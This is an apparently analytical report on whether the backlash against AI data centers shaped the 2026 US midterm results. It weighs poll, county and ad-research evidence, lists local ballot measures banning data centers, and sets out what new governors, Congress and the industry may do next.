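In Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, it was Republicans who attacked Josh Shapiro and David Crowley for having welcomed data centers. Both men probably won, although similar attacks supposedly hurt Husted and Graham. This suggests that the accusation did not move many votes on its own. Party predicts these results much better than who accused whom, though Shapiro and Crowley, unlike Husted, answered the attacks on television.

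The Republicans Abbott and Ramaswamy both turned against data centers in the summer and still lost, and Mike Rogers probably did too in Michigan. They might have lost by more if they hadn't changed position, or voters may not have believed them. In Florida, the candidate with the stricter plan probably lost. In Alaska, where Mary Peltola had told viewers that data centers were pushing up their bills, the Senate race was still too close to call the day after the election.

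Voters had plenty of other reasons to turn against Republicans. Pat Garofalo works for the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, and is sympathetic to the data center revolt. Even so, Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory. Garofalo writes that few people predicted how large it would be. Some additional cause may explain the unexpected size, but the size alone doesn't show what that cause was.

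Republicans' own ads may also have lost them votes by promoting an unpopular president. Newsweek reported that party officials bet on turning out Trump's base by featuring him prominently, and that his super PAC spent hundreds of millions of dollars promoting him and his agenda.

### Did pro-AI Republicans lose more often?

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. The morning after the election, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. They included Bresnahan, Scott Perry and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, Bryan Steil and Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, and Mike Carey of Ohio. The magazine concluded that the lawmakers who most favored AI were the most likely to lose.

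The count doesn't establish the conclusion, which is about how many boosters lost. It shows how many of the losers were boosters. To work out what share of boosters lost, we would also need to know how many kept their seats, which the article doesn't report.

Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, but whether boosters were more likely to lose than other Republicans depends on how many boosters there were. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024. If 190 of those members were boosters and 30 were not, the two groups lost at about the same rate, 6.8 percent for boosters and 6.7 percent for the others. If the party was evenly divided, with 110 on each side, the rates were 11.8 percent and 1.8 percent, and boosters were more than six times as likely to lose.

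Newsweek gives Republicans in Congress an average score of 3.64 on data centers, which it labels "Lean Booster", and Democrats 1.97. Supporting data centers was therefore normal for a Republican, which makes the 13 less striking. But the average doesn't show what share of the party counted as boosters, and data centers were only one of five categories in the ratings.

Even a full comparison with the survivors would have to cover only similar districts, because a Republican who won by 40 points in 2024 was safe in 2026 whatever he thought of AI. A fair test would compare how often AI boosters and skeptics lost in equally competitive districts, but there may have been too few skeptics in those districts to tell.

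The 15 were also an early sample. Democrats had won 215 House seats in 2024, so 259 is a gain of about 44. Some of those were open seats or redrawn districts, but many more than 15 incumbents had probably lost by the time counting finished. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans in Newsweek's count were boosters, so the pattern didn't hold there.

Stan reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed also lost. Public First, the network that favors more regulation, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry. This evidence has the same weakness, because most Republicans in close races lost with or without AI money, and a super PAC that spends in close races will back many of them.

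### Counties with data centers

Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, made a better comparison, using 1,540 counties in 16 states. According to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026), counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The group found this pattern in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 governor and Senate races it examined.

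Unlike Newsweek's count, this analysis has a comparison group and measures change within each county. But the 2.2 points is a raw difference. Developers look for land, power lines and fiber-optic cables, often at the edge of a growing city, and such places may have been moving toward Democrats for other reasons.

In one part of its analysis, Humans First tried to address this by comparing counties with and without proposed data centers, all of which Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. After adjusting for past voting, recent trends, population, race and whether the county was rural, it found a gap of 1.1 points. That is the more credible number, though it applies only to very Republican counties where the proposed data centers hadn't been built yet. The group cautioned that its findings show an association and don't prove that data centers caused the shift. It also has an interest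 in persuading Republicans that AI is losing them votes.

The gap probably has little to do with the ads. The country has about 3,100 counties but only 210 television markets, so people in a county with a data center mostly see the same commercials as people in the next county. If the ads had moved everyone in a state by the same amount, Humans First would have found no gap at all. What it measured is closer to the effect of living near a data center. (The ads could still have been more persuasive to people who had one nearby.)

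In the analysis, Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1 percent in the deep-red counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. That looks more like Republicans staying home or skipping a race than switching sides.

The 1.1 percent drop in Republican votes is too small to explain all of the 2.1-point raw gap between deep-red counties with large data centers and those without any projects. In a county that would otherwise have cast 6,000 Republican votes and 4,000 Democratic ones, the drop would remove 66 Republican votes and cut the Republican margin from 20 points to about 19.5. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the counties, or from Democratic gains that were too uneven for the analysis to detect.

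Even the full 2.2 points would have a modest effect on a statewide race. If counties with data centers cast a quarter of a state's votes, an extra shift of that size there would move the statewide result by about half a point.

Other arguments for an effect rest mainly on opinion polls. Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts make such an argument in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. They infer from this and the Republicans' ties to the AI industry that the backlash "may have contributed" to the party's losses. The headline states the effect more confidently than the article does, and the survey, like the exit polls, can't show whether anyone changed their vote.

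Aronoff points to the Democrats' surprise victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign of the role data centers played. One district's result is hard to interpret in a year when Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time, Chow (2026) also wrote that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories more broadly.

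### Reasons to doubt that the ads worked

The most direct evidence that the ads didn't help comes from Dave Vorland, an analyst who compared ad data with the election results. He found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine, which was arguing that data centers had mattered, called this the only evidence to the contrary. It didn't report how large the difference was or what "worse" meant.

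Campaigns concentrate their ads in close races. If a Democrat in a safe seat ran no data center ads and got 70 percent of the vote, while another in a swing seat ran many and got 51 percent, comparing the two would make it look as if the ads had reduced the Democratic vote by 19 points.

Vorland may have avoided that mistake by comparing each Democrat with the party's past results in the same place. That comparison would still have a problem, because Republicans also spend heavily and defend themselves in close races. In a seat that nobody expected to be close, the Republican may have had little money and no time to respond when the wave came. Democrats could then have gained the most ground where the fewest ads of any kind ran, including ads about data centers.

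The comparison could also be biased in the ads' favor, because campaigns probably bought more data center ads where people were already angry about a local project. If Democrats who ran them still did worse, that would be a bad sign for the message. It is hard to say which bias was larger without knowing how Vorland made the comparison, so the finding is little more than a reason to doubt that the ads worked.

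Reason's explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers by November, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out by opposing them. This fits Michigan and Florida, where both nominees campaigned against data centers. It fits Ohio's Senate race and South Carolina less well. Husted ran no ads answering Brown on the issue, and Graham kept supporting data centers, so Democrats should have gained the most from the issue in those two races. Both Democrats won, but so did Acton and Hinojosa, whose opponents had moved much closer to their positions.

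If both sides took the same position, data centers could have mattered a great deal to voters without giving either party an advantage. That would be consistent with calling this a data center election, but it would not support the claim that the ads won votes for Democrats.

According to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post the day before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters, and some candidates had begun to talk about other things. Operatives see private polls and ad tests, so their opinion is some evidence. Republicans had a motive to play down the issue, but Democrats who said the same thing were criticizing their own side's message.

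Their verdict is hard to reconcile with the $173 million that advertisers spent on data center ads. The ads may have worked, but less well than ads about prices or health care, which a consultant comparing messages could fairly call a poor performance. Campaigns may also have produced the ads and booked airtime before the disappointing results came in.

Heatmap, an energy news site that closely follows local fights over data centers, also concluded in *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) that the issue probably didn't flip many votes.

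### What research on campaign ads has found

The clearest way to find out whether an ad works is to show it to a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with the rest, who don't see it. Apart from chance, the two groups should differ only in whether they saw the ad. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 ads on about 34,000 people, some of whom saw an unrelated commercial instead.

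On average, seeing an ad changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed how they planned to vote by about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from no effect. The researchers found little sign that these small averages hid large effects on certain people or from certain kinds of ads, as they had suspected they might. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, for Democrats and Republicans, and inside and outside the battleground states.

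This makes it less likely that data center ads were an exception. But most Americans already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Far fewer knew much about Darline Graham or Paige Cognetti, so a new fact about them could have made more difference.

County-level research supports that distinction. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied election results from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. They followed the same counties over several elections to see whether the vote changed when the balance of advertising changed. They also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where people tend to be alike but may see very different numbers of political ads because they get different stations.

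They found that ads win votes, and that each ad has a much larger effect in races below the presidential level than in presidential ones. The ads worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting more of a candidate's supporters to vote. That is another reason to doubt that ads caused the pattern in Humans First's counties, where the main change was that fewer people voted Republican.

These studies measure how much one side's advertising exceeds the other's. In Ohio, only Democrats ran ads about data centers, but just 36 percent of September's ad spending in the Senate race favored Brown. Judged by volume alone, television advertising overall should have helped Husted. Either Brown's ads were much better than Husted's or, more likely, other things mattered more.

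Ads should have the most effect in a contest like the state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, where many voters know little about the candidates. But the two parties spent about the same amount on data center ads there, so the ads probably canceled out much of each other's effect.

Researchers could use the border method on data center ads if a campaign ran them in one market but not in a neighboring one. Hinojosa's ad for rural Texas markets came close to providing such a test, but the purchase was so small that its effect would be hard to separate from everything else that affects votes.

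### What message tests can show

Tech Oversight took the number of campaigns that bought such ads as a sign that the ads had tested well. Campaigns often test ads. PoliSciData's *How Campaign Experiments Give Well-Financed Campaigns a Persuasion Edge* summarizes a study of 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had the testing company's complete archive, so the results include the failures.

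In the study, some ads were slightly more persuasive than others, and the differences were big enough to be worth knowing about. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were poor at predicting which ones would work, so testing is useful. Campaigns with a lot of money benefit most from testing, because they can show their best ad to millions of people.

That supports only part of Tech Oversight's argument. Suppose a campaign tests three ads that move the vote by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points, and runs the one that scored 0.8. We can infer from this choice that the ad beat the alternatives in the test, perhaps partly by luck, but not that it had a large effect. Many of the campaigns in Tech Oversight's count may also have copied a message from other campaigns without testing it.

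No published 2026 experiment measured whether a data center ad changed how people planned to vote, though public tests measured other things.

In early 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research showed 3,034 people random pairs of complaints about data centers and asked which complaint in each pair concerned them more. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that higher utility costs won 64 percent of their match-ups, more than any other complaint. Pressure on local governments to give up land won 60 percent, and overloading the electrical grid won 59 percent. Conservatives picked utility costs slightly more often than liberals did. The results help explain why campaigns in both parties talked so much about bills, but they only rank complaints against each other. In the same research, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising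 faster than any other.

The Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank, worked with the same firm on a later test. *CAP Message Testing on Utilities Prices and Data Centers* reports that the best messages called for immediate relief from high energy costs, regulation of utilities, and making data centers pay their fair share. Many Democratic ads matched that advice, whether or not their makers had read it. Voters may rate a message highly without changing their vote, since people tend to like messages they already agree with.

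Messages in favor of data centers also tested well. The Rainey Center, a policy research group, told voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Afterward, 37 percent said they had become more supportive and 6 percent less supportive, a net gain of 31 points. The net gain was 28 points for a description of community benefits and 22 points for the White House's ratepayer pledge.

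Those numbers almost certainly overstate the effect. The pollster asked people whether a statement in favor of data centers had made them more supportive, and many will say yes to be agreeable. Reading the statement to a random half of the sample and then asking everyone whether they support data centers would be more reliable. The voters also didn't hear an opponent's reply, which they would have heard in a campaign. Still, candidates almost never tried these arguments in ads, so nobody knows whether the arguments would have helped Husted.

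The University of Virginia ran randomized experiments in 2026. One, described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), compared how people judged data centers, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but to judge a proposed data center by their view of the AI industry as a whole. If so, a candidate who called an opponent a friend of data centers was also linking that opponent to an unpopular industry. The experiment did not measure attitudes toward candidates, however.

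### What a small effect could do in one race

In a hypothetical Senate race, 4 million people vote, roughly the turnout of an Ohio midterm. An ad about data centers that helped the Democrat by the average amount Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found would move 0.7 percent of the people who saw it from the Republican to the Democrat. If every voter saw it and the effect lasted until they voted, 28,000 people would switch. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by 56,000 votes, or 1.4 points.

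That overstates the effect, because not everyone sees the ad and people forget it. If half the voters see it and half the effect lasts until they vote, 7,000 people switch and the margin changes by 14,000 votes, or 0.35 points.

Without the data center ad, the campaign would have run another one, perhaps about grocery prices. If that ad would have moved 0.5 percent of its viewers, choosing data centers as the subject added only 0.2 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, that choice would lead 2,000 people to switch and change the margin by 4,000 votes, or a tenth of a point.

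These are assumptions, and some of them may be too low. People saw the most common ads many times, and several viewings may persuade better than one. An ad about a little-known candidate may also do more than an ad about Trump or Clinton did. If the advantage of the data center ad were five times as large, it would still be worth only 20,000 votes, or half a point. The August poll that had Brown eight points ahead would translate into a lead of 320,000 votes in a race of this size. (Brown's ads had already been running for several weeks by then, so they may have helped build that lead.)

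An effect of a few thousand votes could decide a very close contest. Friedman reported that only a few dozen votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race the day after the election. Data center ads could have decided a race that close, but so could rain in one county or almost any other ad.

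## What did voters decide about data centers directly, and what has followed?

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and nearly all went against the industry. Reason reported the next afternoon that the anti-data-center side had won all but two. Two days later, Bonatesta (2026), writing for Ballotpedia, a reference site on US elections, counted only one exception in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Reason didn't name its two exceptions. The second was probably a measure still being counted when Reason reported, or one that Ballotpedia classified differently.

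### The measures

| What voters decided | Measures | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, often on large ones only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Passed |
| Advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
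| Advisory statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission for a particular site or deal | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
| Extra review of some developments | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Reason described most of the measures as bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Ballotpedia counts 22 of the 41 in those categories, just over half. Another nine, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory and have no legal force.

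Eight Ohio cities and villages amended their charters to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. The closest result was in Oregon, a city near Toledo, where 60.7 percent voted for the ban, according to AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026). The most lopsided was in Granville, with 82.45 percent. (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists Granville and Piqua as outright bans, but AIStockWire's version fits Ballotpedia's totals for Ohio.)

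The bans passed in places with different politics. Oregon is in Lucas County, which Kamala Harris won in 2024. Piqua is in Miami County, which Trump won by a wide margin. Granville is in Licking County, which Trump also won easily, but the village has a liberal arts college and is probably well to the left of the county.

Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day.

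Ballotpedia identified one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Some voters may have objected to its effect on other kinds of projects, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood wanted a data center.

### What a local vote can and can't show

A ballot measure covers one subject and carries no party label, so a Republican in Piqua could support the ban and every Republican candidate on the same ballot. A vote for Sherrod Brown could have been about data centers, grocery prices, the war in Iran or Trump.

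The results also don't depend on whether a yes or a no vote restricted data centers. Of the 40 measures that went against the industry, 27 required a yes vote to restrict data centers and 13 required a no vote. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a polling firm's results tracker, sorts the measures this way to separate people who want restrictions from people who are just voting no. A habit of voting no might help explain why rezoning failed in Wilmington, Ohio, but it would have made the bans less likely to pass.

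The 41 measures are a poor sample of American towns, however, because towns where residents welcomed a data center or had never heard of one had little reason to organize a vote. Gearino (2026) reported in *Inside Ohio’s Revolt Against Data Centers* that activists helped bring about the votes in 10 Ohio communities. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

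Polls suggest that restrictions would also be popular in many other places, though by margins smaller than 40 to 1. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reported. In an August poll by the University of Texas, 57 percent of Texas voters said they would oppose a data center in their community and 30 percent said they would support one (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

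The measures also don't show how much people cared, because someone already filling in a ballot can vote for a ban with no extra effort and without giving up a preferred candidate.

### What the bans will stop

In Oregon, the vote immediately led Vantage Data Centers to announce that its project would not go ahead "as proposed". The company may still come back with a smaller design or build somewhere else.

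Elsewhere the bans may change little. Granville's organizers called theirs largely symbolic, because nobody had proposed a data center in the village. Piqua had already signed development and utility agreements with Meta, and it's unclear whether the ban applies to that project. In Trenton, Amazon's 18-building site is outside the city limits, so the ban doesn't apply to it. A developer with a large enough budget can often find land just outside a municipality's limits.

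Opponents want to extend the bans to bigger places. Columbus has let petitioners start collecting the just over 12,000 signatures they need for a 2027 vote on banning large data centers in Ohio's capital (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027*). Some activists in Gearino's article want a statewide ban. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled three more local votes for December.

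### What the new governors can do

In 34 governor's races that the Associated Press had called, 32 winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

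The promises were very public, with campaigns spending more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact's post-election count. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. The total is more than twice the $173 million reported on October 31, and probably includes primaries, the last days of the campaign and ads that mentioned data centers only in passing.

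In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, has promised a moratorium on new data center permits until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. She wants to end all subsidies for data centers and make their water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply. Companies would have to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She said in an interview quoted in *Post-election data centers* (Reece, 2026) that her priority was to let communities decide "if and how" data centers come in.

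Governor Greg Abbott has restricted data centers in Texas through his own orders, but these evidently haven't stopped all permitting. On September 21 he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until they had completed state audits of their effects on the grid and water supplies. This went further than his August freeze on grid connections. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after he ordered a moratorium. Some of those may have been routine steps.

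Foxhall (2026) reported in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that the commission had resumed its reviews by November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost. Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would change his mind after the election. The timing fits, but he had always tied the pause to the audits, so it was going to end at some point. Regulators now have about nine weeks to approve projects before Hinojosa can order them to stop.

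Hinojosa will have more lasting influence through appointments. *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) reported that the state's incoming leaders can name new environmental regulators. But the commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so she may have to wait to replace some of them.

Her other plans need the legislature, because she can't repeal a tax exemption, require union labor or ban nondisclosure agreements by order. Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans kept the Senate. If senators reject her bills, she can keep the moratorium going, which gives those who want more data centers a reason to negotiate. She and the senators may agree most easily on repealing the tax exemption, which Abbott had also called for.

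In Ohio, Amy Acton called for a conditional moratorium on data centers in July, according to Ingles (2026) in *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium*. Kathy Hochul imposed New York's moratorium by executive order, as The Highland County Press reported in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*. Acton might also be able to act without waiting for legislators, depending on how much authority Ohio law gives her over permits. She will also choose regulators, a power that Henry (2026) highlighted before the election in *Candidates Highlight Data Center Plans*.

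Republicans kept control of Ohio's legislature but lost their supermajority in the state House. That makes it harder for legislators to override Acton if she vetoes bills that help the industry, but she still needs Republican votes to pass a bill. The most promising area for a deal is ending the sales tax exemption, because Republican legislators already voted to do that in 2025, though a repeal might not affect existing agreements.

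Georgia's Democratic governor-elect also promised a moratorium, Mansoor reported. Georgia's governor has less control over electricity rates than governors who appoint their utility regulators, because voters elect the state's Public Service Commission. Republicans kept the state Senate, and control of the House was still undecided two days after the election, so any new law will probably need votes from both parties.

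David Crowley of Wisconsin may be the governor best placed to keep such a promise, because Democrats won both houses of the state legislature. He opposed a moratorium when he won the nomination, but ABC News reported that he later backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and also backed ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Two days after the election, however, he said he was considering milder rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use, require community support for a project, and protect ratepayers and taxpayers from its energy costs.

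### Congress

Senator Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act would have required states to consider standards for dividing up the electricity costs of data centers, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). States could have considered the standards and then rejected them. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in the outgoing Congress, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". That was a fair description, but Democrats also had an obvious reason not to give Husted a new law to campaign on.

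Members of Congress had already introduced several stronger bills. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. The bipartisan GRID Act would stop new facilities that need 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid. Developers could presumably still build them with their own power plants, as some in Texas were already planning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went furthest, with a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also supported a moratorium.

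Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone will probably introduce a moratorium again in the new Congress, but that its prospects are unclear. He thought additional federal mandates were more likely, because many Democrats no longer believe voluntary promises are enough. The White House's ratepayer protection pledge is one such voluntary promise.

Trump can veto any of these bills. Based on the seats they had won by November 6, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override him. Ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, so they would need six Republicans even to get a bill through the Senate. A bill that makes data centers pay their own grid costs could plausibly attract those six, but a construction ban almost certainly couldn't.

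### The White House and the industry

Trump hasn't changed his position. After Hinojosa's victory, he said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said its members would keep building in Texas.

Other companies and lobbyists were more conciliatory. On November 5 OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". Clear rules would suit a company that faces a different ban in each town, and national or state rules might be milder than what voters in Granville chose. At the end of the month the industry in Ohio said it would work to earn local trust, according to *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026). Senate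 Republicans' campaign committee had given AI companies the same advice in its August memo.

### The fall in AI stocks

The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5. Reece quotes NPR, which attributed the drop to fears of a Democratic crackdown on AI and put the lost market value at more than $2 trillion.

The election was probably only part of the cause. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. The index closed about 12 percent below its October record, so it had already lost roughly 7 percent before that day. Investors knew by the morning of November 4 that Democrats had done very well and that Hinojosa had won, so if the result alone had driven prices, the big fall should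 have come a day earlier.

Investors had specific reasons to worry about Texas, which was due to get a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites. Morgan Stanley listed Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to the state, and said changes in state policy could also hurt power companies such as Vistra and NRG. Baird, another financial firm, said a moratorium could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave. Reuters described the data center industry in Texas as thrown into uncertainty (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*).

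### The case against restrictions

Opponents of the new restrictions argue that communities will lose money. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the Associated Press that moratoriums would have "real world consequences", including the loss of tax revenue and of payments from technology companies. He also said data centers encourage investment in domestic manufacturing. A ban costs a local government the most if it would have charged the data center full property taxes, and much less if it planned to waive most of those taxes for 15 years or more, as many in Ohio have done.

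Tim Profeta of Duke University made an environmental version of this argument, telling Edwards that, "done right", the investment could pay for clean energy and a stronger grid. A long ban would avoid the pollution but also give up that money. Profeta expected new Democratic leaders to look for ways to allow responsible development, perhaps after a pause.

Another argument is that developers will build somewhere else. This is quite convincing for a single town, but local bans also have a weakness, because many of a data center's harms spread beyond the town that hosts it. If a company moves a project from Oregon, Ohio, to Pennsylvania, Oregon avoids the noise and keeps its land, but the project would still push up the capacity price that Oregon's households pay, because both places are on the PJM grid. People who voted for a ban mainly to lower their electricity bills may be disappointed.

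Trump's main strategic argument, the AI race with China, is in tension with the argument that banned projects will relocate. If they mostly move to other states, the country keeps nearly all of its computing power. National capacity suffers only if the projects can't move or take years to do so.

A moratorium in Texas is much more likely to have that effect than one in Granville. So much construction is planned in Texas that other states would struggle to find the land and grid connections to replace it quickly, and many of them have just elected governors who want tougher rules. But Hinojosa's moratorium would apply only to new permits, so construction could continue on data centers that already have theirs.
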